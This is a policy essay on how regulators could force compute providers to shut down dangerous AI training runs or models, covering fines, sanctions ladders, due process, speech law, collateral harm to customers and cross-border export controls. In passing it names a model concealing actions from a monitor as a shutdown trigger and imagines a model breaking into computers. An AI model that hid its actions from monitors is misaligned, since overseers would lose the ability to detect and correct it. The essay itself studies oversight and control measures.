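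The same comparison applies to a compute provider told to disconnect one customer. The cluster of 30,000 chips earns about $4 million a day in rent, so a $20 million fine would outweigh it. SpaceX receives about $41 million a day from Anthropic for Colossus 1, about twice the fine. Disconnecting Anthropic would cost SpaceX less if it could rent the chips to someone else, but it would have to find a tenant of similar size.

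Companies can have reasons besides a fine to obey an order. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order the same evening, and that order threatened criminal as well as civil penalties. Managers may also fear losing government contracts or customers' trust. These calculations therefore show when a fine alone is too small to deter a company, but not whether the company would defy an order.

Legislators could raise the fine, perhaps by setting it as a share of revenue. A large enough daily fine would eventually bankrupt, and so effectively close, a company that kept refusing to comply, but the regulator would have little control over when the machines stopped. In the meantime, a developer close to finishing a valuable model might treat the fine as part of the cost of training it. A regulator that needs training to stop the same day must have a way to shut down the machines.

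### Persuasion first, closure last

A regulator can have the power to stop machines without using it routinely. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid", which *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* describes as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up through warnings and fines, and at the top it can close the business. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate.

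In Becker's formula, every company acts only to maximise profit. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws, and that punishing them from the start causes resentment and organised resistance. But companies that care only about money will exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone. Persuasion works better when the regulator can also impose a severe penalty, which ideally it hardly ever has to use.

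A penalty can also be too severe to be a credible threat. A regulator that can only send letters or revoke licences will rarely dare to revoke one, because almost no breach seems bad enough, and the companies it regulates will notice. A compute regulator whose only serious power was to close data centres would have this problem, especially with the biggest cloud companies.

### What closing a large cloud would do

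Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft had 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). If AWS closed, the other providers together would have to grow by about 35% to replace it (26 ÷ 74). Even at the past year's market growth rate of 55%, which Synergy called unprecedented, that would take around eight months. This estimate is rough because the shares measure spending rather than machines.

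An accident in October 2025 resembled such a closure on a small scale. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of an automated program that updated the same internet address records. One copy was running late and overwrote a new set of records with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database service that many other services use, without an internet address in northern Virginia.

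Engineers repaired the records in under three hours, but the resulting failures lasted until about fourteen and a half hours after the outage began. The outage disrupted roughly 70,000 organisations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). In Britain it affected customers of Lloyds Banking Group and the tax authority, according to MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*. The risk analysis firm CyberCube estimated insurers' losses at between $38 million and $581 million and expected a limited impact, partly because AWS recovered quickly.

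A regulator's closure of AWS would be far worse than the October outage. DW called that outage the most significant internet disruption since 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crippled systems in hospitals, banks and airports. But virtual machines that were already running stayed up during the October outage, and the main difficulty was starting new ones. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them. Closing the whole company would stop the running machines and cut off access to the copies, and no engineers would be working to restore them.

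Closing even one site could affect customers elsewhere. During the AWS outage in northern Virginia, some people outside that region could not sign in to manage their AWS accounts, and for about an hour and a half some customers in every region could not query their data in Redshift, an AWS data storage product.

A government that shut down AWS over missing identity checks would therefore do more harm than almost any breach it was punishing. Amazon knows this, and it also knows that the US government left the TikTok law unenforced for a year, even though losing a video app would do less harm than losing access to hospital records.

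The threat is much more credible against a provider that mainly serves AI developers. CoreWeave has about 2% of the market and SpaceX 3%, and presumably few hospitals keep patient records with either. Market share is only a first indication, since a small provider might host an essential service that cannot move. Before threatening to shut down a provider, a regulator would need to know who depends on it and how long they would need to leave.

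### What banking regulators do

Governments have faced the same difficulty with banks. In 2012 HSBC admitted failing to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money through its accounts. US prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case in return for $1.9 billion and five years of outside monitoring. A report by Republican staff of a House committee later found that senior officials had rejected a recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system.

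They were much less hesitant with ABLV, which RFE/RL's *Latvian Bank To Be Dissolved Amid Charges Of Illicit Deals* calls Latvia's third-largest bank. To make most payments in dollars, a foreign bank needs access to an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) forbid American banks to provide one to any foreign bank it finds to be a serious money-laundering concern. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN proposed such a ban for ABLV, which it accused of helping customers, including some linked to North Korea's missile programme, to launder money and evade sanctions.

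Depositors began withdrawing their money the next day. ABLV asked Latvia's central bank for €480 million in emergency loans and received €297 million. On 19 February, the Latvian regulator stopped the bank from making payments, on the instructions of the European Central Bank (ECB). Four days later the ECB declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The ECB's *'Failing or Likely to Fail' Assessment of ABLV Bank, AS* (2019) notes that the bank had met its capital requirements at the end of 2017. It also mentions two earlier banks that left the market in similar circumstances.

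ABLV Bank collapsed within ten days of FinCEN proposing a measure against it. *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018) gave the public until 17 April to comment, almost eight weeks after the ECB's decision. FinCEN never put the measure into force and eventually withdrew the proposal, noting that ABLV had lost its banking licence and was in liquidation, and that Latvian authorities had pursued past illicit activity at the bank.

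Depositors believed the threat because the United States could carry it out with little harm to itself. Most of the damage fell in Latvia. A US regulator could not shut down an American cloud company that American hospitals depend on without doing much more harm at home.

A cloud company would also collapse more slowly than a bank, because depositors can ask for their money at any time, while a cloud customer has to move its data and find other machines. Publicly proposing to close a provider might still frighten away new customers and lenders, which could destroy a company the regulator only meant to correct. A regulator should therefore not make such a proposal merely to gain leverage.

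For banks that matter more to the public, regulators have developed measures that leave customers connected:

- **A monitor.** An outside expert watches the bank's compliance and reports on it, as at HSBC. The bank keeps operating, but monitoring is only as good as the monitor. *Compliance Gatekeepers* finds that such advisers rarely face lawsuits, even after colossal failures.
- **A limit on growth.** In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted until 2025, and customers could use their accounts throughout.
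- **Resolution.** Authorities take control of a failing bank and keep its essential services running, often by moving them to a new owner. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, American regulators moved its deposits to a temporary bank that opened on Monday.

The EU's Single Resolution Board saw no public interest in resolving the bank ABLV, so Latvia wound it up (ECB, 2018). It would be just as sensible to decide whether the public needs a compute provider's services before deciding whether to rescue or close the company.

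Resolution would be harder to copy than the other two. Bank regulators take over banks that are out of money, and they have plans and experienced staff ready. But a cloud company that refuses to check its customers may be highly profitable, and no regulator has people who could run AWS. A realistic version would keep most employees and replace only the managers who control customer checks and large AI orders. It would need new legislation and detailed plans that providers had filed in advance.

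### A ladder of sanctions for compute providers

These measures can fill the gap between a fine and closure. The ladder below combines them with the pyramid's principle of starting low.

| Sanction | Effect on customers | Breach that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective order with a deadline | Some must supply documents | An outdated threshold or missed checks, with no sign of intent |
| Daily fine and a monitor | None directly | A missed deadline or a false certificate of compliance |
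| Ban on new large AI customers | Large AI developers must go elsewhere for new compute | Repeated failures or an open refusal to check customers |
| Isolation of the AI cluster | Those using the cluster lose service; the rest of the cloud keeps running | Breaking the ban, or refusing an order to disconnect a dangerous customer |
| Outside manager | Lawful customers keep their service | Continued defiance by a provider that essential services depend on |
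| Closure | Everyone loses service | Continued defiance by a provider whose lawful customers can move, or a business built on evading checks |

If a provider is still using a threshold of 10^26 operations six weeks after the regulator lowered it to 10^25, the corrective order would require it to update its software and check every customer it had wrongly accepted. If the mistake was honest, the regulator should take no further action. If the monitor later finds that managers restored the old threshold, that would justify banning the provider from taking on new large customers, but it would still be far from enough to justify a shutdown.

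The ban on new customers is probably the most useful step against a big cloud company, because the regulator can impose it without disconnecting anyone. AWS's revenue was $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, $13 billion more than a year earlier, or about $141 million more a day. If large AI customers accounted for a sixth of that increase, then by the end of a year-long ban AWS would be losing more revenue each day than it would from a $20 million fine. The ban would also have to cover big new orders from existing customers, or AWS could keep growing through those.

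Before isolating the cluster by cutting its links to the internet and between its servers, the provider must know that nothing else depends on it. The 2025 outage suggests that even AWS's engineers can miss such dependencies. Regulators could require a yearly test in which the provider isolates part of a cluster and confirms that its other services still work. A provider that passed could no longer argue that isolation would disrupt hospitals.

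The choice between an outside manager and closure should depend on who would be hurt. Closure is a credible last step against a specialist provider with a few AI customers, but not against AWS or Microsoft, and a law that treated it as credible against them would weaken the lesser sanctions. Replacing the managers is a more credible threat to a large company because most of the harm falls on the people who made the decision not to comply.

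Starting at the bottom also takes time. If the regulator allowed 30 days at each step, it would reach isolation on day 90 of the 97-day training run. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach suits breaches that can wait, such as poor record keeping, but not a model that is breaking into other companies' computers. In an emergency like that, the regulator should be able to go straight to isolation and return to a lower step once the danger has passed.

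In ordinary cases, fixed deadlines would make the lower steps more credible. The law could impose the fine automatically when a corrective order expires, and the ban automatically if the fault continues, unless the regulator publishes a reason for waiting. Providers could then no longer count on officials hesitating. Officials should still decide case by case whether to order isolation or any higher step, because they need to check first, for example, whether a hospital has moved its records out.

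## What legal limits protect providers and their customers?

A provider and some of the people who depend on it can challenge a shutdown order in court. In the United States, the provider would probably argue that officials acted without hearing its side, or that the order restricted speech. In Europe, lawful customers might have a stronger case than the provider, because the European Court of Human Rights has ruled against governments that blocked innocent websites along with illegal ones.

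### Acting before a hearing

The US Constitution bars the federal government from taking anyone's property without "due process of law", which usually means letting the owner respond first. The test for exceptions comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which officials had ended a worker's disability payments without a hearing. The justices weighed the worker's interest in the payments, the risk of a wrong decision and how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of more hearings.

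In Mathews v. Eldridge, the US Supreme Court decided that a hearing after disability benefits ended was enough. Officials had relied mainly on doctors' written reports, which are less prone to error than judgments about a witness's honesty. A worker who eventually won would also receive every missed payment.

An AI company would be worse off on both points than a person disputing a disability payment. Experts may disagree about how dangerous a model is, and the AI Kill Switch Act offers no compensation for sales lost to a mistaken order. But the government could have a much stronger reason to act quickly against an AI company, because a dispute over a disability payment puts nobody else in danger.

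The U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) is a closer parallel. In December 1986, a grand jury charged the president of a small Iowa bank with lying to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month without first giving him a hearing. The law allowed him a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60 days.

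The Court unanimously upheld this procedure. It accepted that officials may sometimes act first if an important public interest requires speed and there is "substantial assurance" that they have a proper basis. The grand jury's charge mattered a great deal because it showed that an independent body had already found probable cause.

The Court also said that whether a delay in the hearing after a suspension is acceptable depends on the harm the delay does, the government's reason for it and the chance that the first decision was wrong. Ninety days was acceptable for the banker. In the earlier case *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), even 15 days was too long, because a horse trainer whom New York had suspended after a drug test on his horse was likely to serve the whole suspension before any hearing.

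The AI Kill Switch Act compares well with the banking law on speed, since a company would get an answer to its request for reconsideration within seven days of the order. But the answer would come from the Secretary of Homeland Security, who gave the order. No independent body would have to make a finding before the order, and the officials the Secretary must consult also work for the President. The bill sets no deadline for the appeals court, so a shutdown as short as Anthropic's could end before any judge ruled on it.

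Proposals that require a court order first, such as Anthropic's draft, avoid most of these problems, but the shutdown may come too late. A law could shorten the delay by letting federal magistrate judges approve shutdown orders by telephone, as they already can with search warrants. The judge would hear only one side, so the company would still need a proper hearing soon afterwards. But the order would rest on an independent finding, as the banker's suspension did.

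Mistakes are costly in both directions. Let p be the chance that a system really is dangerous, D the damage it would do while a court considered the case, and L the loss from a needless shutdown over the same period. Acting first is cheaper on average if

p × D > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L ÷ (L + D)

If a judge takes two days to rule, needlessly shutting down the model in the earlier example, which earned $74 million a day, would cost $148 million in sales, not counting customers' losses. Pausing a training run on 30,000 rented chips for the same two days would waste about $8 million in rent, and the developer could resume from its last checkpoint.

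| Order | Loss if the order is a mistake | Damage if officials wait | How sure officials should be before acting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a popular model | $148 million | $100 million | 60% |
| Switch off a popular model | $148 million | $1 billion | 13% |
| Pause a training run | $8 million | $100 million | 7% |

Officials will rarely know these numbers, but the comparison suggests they can justify pausing a training run on much weaker evidence than switching off a product that millions of people use. A missed identity check or an outdated threshold does little damage by itself in two days, so the regulator should hold the hearing before acting.

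### Whether a shutdown restricts speech

American courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but she allowed the developer to rely on its users' right to receive information.

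A regulator could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) to defend closing a compute provider. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing an adult bookstore over prostitution on the premises, because the state was punishing conduct unrelated to the books. A rule that providers must identify their customers is likewise unrelated to what those customers say. The defence is weaker if officials shut down a model because of its answers. They could argue that working code for a cyberattack is more like a tool than an opinion, but they could hardly say that about a model's views on the government.

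Officials may also try to avoid the question by privately pressing a cloud company to drop a customer. The Seventh Circuit's *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015) shows how well such pressure can work. Thomas Dart, an Illinois sheriff, had already lost a lawsuit against Craigslist when he tried to cut off Backpage, a similar advertising site. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, told them to "cease and desist", and cited the federal money-laundering law. A Visa employee said messages from the sheriff's office "could easily be taken for blackmail".

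Visa later swore that it had not felt threatened, but the judges did not believe it, noting that the card companies had ignored similar complaints from private citizens. The companies also had little reason to resist. Backpage's entire revenue in 2014 was $135 million, about 0.6% of the two companies' combined $22 billion, and they earned only fees on part of Backpage's revenue. A cloud company would probably give up a small AI developer just as easily. SpaceX would have far more reason to go to court to keep the rent Anthropic pays.

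The Supreme Court took a similar view in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that after a school shooting, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), the justices unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. They wrote that "a government official cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing ..." a passage quoted in FIRE's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*.

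To decide whether an official coerced a company, courts consider her tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. Vullo, a New York financial regulator, could investigate and fine insurers, so even a polite suggestion from her was hard to ignore. A Commerce Department official who controls chip exports has similar power over a cloud company. Officials can still criticise an AI developer in public, explain the law to its suppliers and prosecute real violations.

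The NRA's victory did not bring it damages. The appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), which protects officials from personal liability unless the law was already clear. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand in February 2026 (Foretek, 2026). A court can still order an official to stop making threats, as one did for Backpage.

Both rulings protect only speech. If an official quietly persuaded a cloud company to drop a developer over missing paperwork, the First Amendment might not help, and the developer would have no official order to appeal. A law that required every demand for disconnection to be a written order would give the developer something to appeal.

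### Customers who broke no rule

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every EU member. A Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, because one site on it allegedly insulted the country's founder. The block also cut off a doctoral student's unrelated academic website. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the student's freedom of expression under the Convention.

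The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar mistake in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020). In December 2012, Russia's drug control agency ordered a block on a website of folk tales about cannabis. The authorities blocked the site's IP address, which it shared with other sites on the same American host, including Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing. Russian readers could not reach his site for about three months. He told the court that Russia was blocking more than 3.9 million lawful sites in this way by October 2017.

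Russia replied that it had warned the host and waited five days before blocking the address. Its own Constitutional Court had told Kharitonov to take the matter up with the host. The European judges were not persuaded. They objected that:

- nobody had to assess the effect on other sites before blocking an address;
- no court or other independent body had approved the block;
- the authorities did not have to notify the owners of the other sites, and Kharitonov could not see the decision;
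- Russian courts had not weighed the harm to him against the purpose of the block.

Russia had to pay him €12,000, according to Access Now's *Collateral website blocking unlawful* (2020). The European Court of Human Rights ruled the same day in *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), about a site that stayed blocked after its owner had removed the prohibited material. Users can sometimes complain too. legalblog.ie's *Internet Access [ECHR]* describes a case in which the court accepted that a long block on YouTube had affected the rights of academics who actively used it.

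Closing a shared data centre resembles blocking a shared address, but it does more harm because customers also lose their machines. The best argument for closing one anyway is that a regulator sometimes has no narrower option, for instance when a bulletproof host keeps moving criminals between servers. These judgments allow some orders that affect bystanders, but they require the authorities to consider those effects first. A regulator would struggle to justify closing a whole data centre if the provider could have disconnected one account or isolated one cluster.

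Customers may also need their files after a shutdown. US authorities shut down the file-storage site Megaupload in January 2012 on copyright charges. Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, lost access to his videos and was still trying to recover them in court years later. The company that owned many of the servers complained that storing the data, about 25 petabytes, cost it $9,000 a day. Nobody had decided in advance who should pay to keep innocent users' files.

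The EU's Data Act now gives cloud customers at least 30 days to retrieve their data when they switch providers, but this only helps if the provider is still operating. The AI Kill Switch Act gives customers no right to retrieve their files. TechTarget sensibly suggests that businesses address AI shutdowns in their contracts with suppliers, but a contract claim won't recover files from a server that is no longer running.

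Compensation for a shutdown is also doubtful. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but courts often refuse payment when officials are enforcing the law. In 2015, police near Denver wrecked Leo Lech's house while trying to arrest an armed shoplifter who had hidden there. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the Constitution did not entitle Lech to compensation. A cloud customer who lost a business because its provider was shut down for a violation could expect a similar ruling.

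A statute could compensate bystanders more generously. Paying for all their lost profits might be so expensive that officials would never act. Covering the cost of moving data and renting replacement machines would be much cheaper and would still give officials a reason to keep their orders narrow.

### The risk of abuse

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could help governments suppress dissent and let large companies use the state against their competitors. Records of who uses which chips would also attract spies and criminals. A court has ruled that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, so the political danger is real.

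Two sceptics, Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, have raised concerns about privacy and central control. Thierer, a policy analyst, has long argued that digital technology flourished because people could mostly build things without asking permission. Howard, an AI researcher, warned in 2023 that licensing and monitoring AI models would concentrate power in governments and a few approved companies. On this view, the power to shut down services could be as dangerous as the harm it is meant to prevent.

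One answer to the sceptics is that the few companies that own most AI compute already have much of the power to cut off customers, because their contracts often allow it. Sastry and colleagues see no sign that providers have used this power for political ends, though they think it could happen. Published rules might protect customers from a provider's arbitrary decisions. But a customer whom Amazon drops can try Microsoft, while a government order can bind every provider in the country, so the sceptics are right to demand stricter limits on the state.

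Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

1. **Leave out small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI.** They estimate that data centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.
2. **Protect privacy.** A regulator might learn only whether a job complied with the rules, without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. **Use compute controls only where prevention is justified.** This mainly means harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.
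4. **Review thresholds and controlled technologies at least once a year.**
5. **Write legal safeguards into the statute.** These include limits on which companies and information the rules cover, public consultation, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors and judicial review.

The third safeguard restricts shutdowns the most. A provider can pay a fine for using an outdated threshold, so that breach alone would not justify closing it. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could justify a shutdown, because no fine or lawsuit could make up for the deaths. The first safeguard protects ordinary computer users well, but it may weaken with time. If people learn to train dangerous models on many gaming chips, a government will have to choose between monitoring consumer hardware and relying on other tools.

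### What a defensible statute would contain

The AI Kill Switch Act already has some features that would help a shutdown law withstand these objections. The table compares the draft before the U.S. House of Representatives with a version that would be easier to defend.

| Feature | AI Kill Switch Act | A more defensible version |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Four kinds of incident, including any action a model conceals from a monitor | An incident that threatens serious harm |
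| Written reasons | A report to Congress | Reasons for the company within a day |
| Named decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary, with a judge's approval by telephone unless no judge is available in time |
| Narrowest workable target | Action "proportionate" to the incident | A written explanation of why a smaller order would not work |
| Expiry date | None | 14 days, unless a judge extends the order |
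| Fast review | Reconsideration by the Secretary within five days; no deadline for the court | A full court hearing before the order expires |
| Uninvolved customers | A warning where practicable | A warning, access to their data, payment of direct costs and a right to be heard |

The banking law in the Mallen case shows why the trigger needs to be defined carefully. The original 1966 version gave suspended bankers no hearing and gave the FDIC little guidance about when to suspend them. After a court found the lack of a hearing unconstitutional in 1976, Congress added one, along with a standard based on the threat to depositors or to public confidence in the bank. Judges can also use a standard like this to review the decision.

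Written reasons for a shutdown could reveal secrets, such as a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The regulator could give the full evidence to the judge and to company lawyers with security clearance, and publish a shorter version. This would be slower than sending a private letter, but it would make it much harder to use safety as a pretext for punishing a critic.

The 14-day limit comes from ordinary court practice. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. In the training example, a mistaken order of that length would waste about $56 million in rent, a substantial loss that a company able to afford such a run could probably survive. Because the order expires, officials also have to return to court to keep it in force, so a shutdown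 cannot continue just because nobody has reviewed it.

To target a shutdown narrowly, officials must know which customers share the machines, and usually only the provider can tell them. The law should require providers to keep a list of these customers ready. A provider that refuses to hand over the list should not be able to defeat the shutdown order later by pointing to customers it concealed.

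Those customers should still be able to ask the judge for an exception themselves. A hospital that needs another week to move its records has different interests from a provider trying to stay in business, so it should not have to depend on the provider's lawyers. Customers should keep access to their stored data for at least 30 days, and the government should pay for this if the provider can't. The customer under investigation should not get this access, because it could use it to copy a dangerous model and run it elsewhere.

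## What if the provider is in another country?

A shutdown law may have no effect on a data centre abroad. Governments can pass laws about what people do in other countries, but under international law they need the host country's permission to send officials there to enforce them. An international court stated this rule in 1927, in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. An American regulator could send a shutdown order to a Malaysian company, but Malaysian police would have no duty to carry it out.

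The provider's nationality can matter more than the data centre's location. If an American company runs a data centre in Ireland, a US regulator can order its headquarters to switch off the machines, which staff can probably do from the United States. The June 2026 order took Anthropic's models offline worldwide because one company in California controlled them. But the host country can interfere. An EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, such as those on Cuba. If the EU passed a similar law on AI, the US could order the Irish subsidiary to disconnect a customer while EU law forbade it to comply.

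The regulator has the least power when both the company and the data centre are foreign. It then has to put pressure on the company through something it needs from abroad, usually chips or banking, or persuade the host government to act.

### What chip licences can reach

Sanctions can cut a provider off from banks and suppliers, but the Russian host Aeza apparently kept operating after the US Treasury sanctioned it. Advanced chips are harder to replace than banking services, so the United States can attach conditions to their sale. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China requires the buyer to check its customers. According to the Federal Register, the rule also limits shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States.

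These conditions are strongest before the chips are delivered. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department said it would require licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that data centres did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

Refusing spare parts would not stop a training run quickly either. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted a 54-day run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, the cluster would have lost only 1.3% of its chips.

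A ban on new chips harms a provider gradually, over several years. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, a provider that could not buy new chips would have half its original share after one year and an eighth after three. This would seriously threaten a cloud company that wants to grow, but not one that only needs its existing chips for one more training run.

### The American rule of November 2026

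The United States used this power most directly against overseas providers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule described earlier that requires a licence for chips bound for data centres with large Chinese customers. The rule took effect on 19 November and applies to re-exports and transfers as well as exports. A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), there are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

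The threshold is the 12,000,000 units of processing performance described earlier, or about 760 H100 chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected sites.

A data centre's owner or operator may also need a licence long after the chips arrive. If it starts supplying significant compute to a Chinese company, the rule treats this as a new use of the chips, even though nothing has crossed a border. The rule therefore restricts whom foreign compute providers can serve, but based on the customer's nationality rather than whether the customer uses AI safely.

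Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule does not specify these restrictions or their duration, and it gives nobody the power to disconnect a customer.

A provider that relied on the Bureau of Industry and Security's published opinions has a good argument against being punished for earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the Bureau confirmed in 2014 its view that export controls did not cover cloud computing. Yet Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether those arrangements were legal.

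The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in online shops. This spares a lot of ordinary business, but the chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is running.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on illegally. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but the exporter has to file reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those five countries, which will not make local governments more willing to help.

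The Bureau also threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict their exports to the United States, require more licences or lower their standing in the American export system. These penalties could hurt a host government much more than losing one data centre, so they are probably the most powerful part of the rule.

Whether the United States would use them depends partly on its trade policy. According to Inquisitr's summary of an Axios report, the Commerce Department delayed action on remote access for a year because Secretary Lutnick feared more trade tension with China. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council eventually wrote the rule instead. A provider in Malaysia could reasonably wonder whether the next trade negotiation will weaken the rule.

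### Malaysia and the American blacklist

On 23 November the Bureau added seven companies to its Entity List, which in practice stops them from buying advanced American chips. They included Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. The next day, Malaysia's trade ministry said that an investment agency, Mida, would notify every data centre operator in the country and advise them not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

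In a statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, the Malaysian ministry spoke only of "advising" operators and announced no penalty for those that refuse. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) called this an order. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, quotes the ministry's promise to act against anyone "found to have contravened any laws", but ignoring advice does not normally break a law. Malaysia has required permits for exporting American AI chips since July 2025, but an operator that only hosts a company does not export any chips.

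So an operator that kept serving Speedmatrix would apparently face no Malaysian penalty for that alone. It would still take a considerable risk, because the Bureau could add it to the same list or refuse licences for its next chips. Few operators would want to annoy Mida either, because it also handles tax incentives for investors.

Malaysia had strong reasons to cooperate. It accounts for more than half of the data centre capacity under construction in a group of Southeast Asian countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Tan reports that 55 of its 117 approved data centre projects are operating, which leaves 62 that presumably still need chips. Thailand may also become stricter. *Anutin Orders Rules to Stop Foreign Data Center Abuse* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) reported in September that the Thai prime minister had ordered new rules for foreign operators.

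Malaysia's response shows that a host government can act within a day and can reach machines the United States cannot. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If those chips were still there, YTL could cut off their power or network connection.

Acting this quickly made the process less fair. No Malaysian court examined the American evidence, and Speedmatrix got no hearing before the ministry told every possible host to avoid it. The ministry also had to explain that one of the seven, PT Megaspeed, was neither a Malaysian company nor a data centre operator or tenant in the country. Companies can also easily get around a list of names, as Aeza did when it moved infrastructure to a new British company.

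### How much compute escapes the controls

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If they were all H100s in one place, 140,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks, but smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

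Cases that reach court involve far fewer chips than the estimates. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Either investigators catch only a small share of the trade, or the estimates are too high, or both.

The accusations against Megaspeed are much larger in scale. Inquisitr, citing reports based on the Wall Street Journal, says Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and arranged almost $12 billion of orders for Chinese companies. At the same assumed price, $4 billion would buy about 133,000 chips, nearly as many as the think tank estimated were smuggled in all of 2024. But the purchases do not prove smuggling, and a company could legally rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers at the time.

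Renting abroad was attractive because it did not require smuggling. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Shanghai AI company to use. At a peak speed of 2,500 trillion operations per second, those chips amount to:

2,300 × 2,500 × 16 = 92,000,000 units

This is more than seven times the limit in the November rule. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. The rule should make such arrangements much harder, because a large data centre has a known address and its operator usually wants more chips. It is too early to tell whether customers will obtain licences, move to other countries or hide behind companies with different owners.

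The controls still have some effect despite this avoidance. Smuggled chips cost more and come without normal support, and renting abroad takes time to arrange. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But a regulator trying to stop one dangerous training run may need more than a control that mostly raises the price.

### When no single provider matters

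Closing a provider achieves less if a developer can train one model across several countries. One of the startup experiments mentioned earlier was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company trained in 2024 on computers on three continents. It used one trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22

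A run of 10^26 operations is about 1,700 times larger. If runs spread over such distances grew tenfold every year, they would reach that size in a little over three years, around the beginning of 2028. This growth rate is an assumption, and larger models may be much harder to train this way.

Suppose it becomes possible, and a developer splits the 30,000 chips in the earlier example equally among five countries. If one country closed its site on the first day, the run would take about 121 days instead of 97. To make it take more than a year, a regulator would need four of the five countries to close their sites, including those that earn the most from renting out chips.

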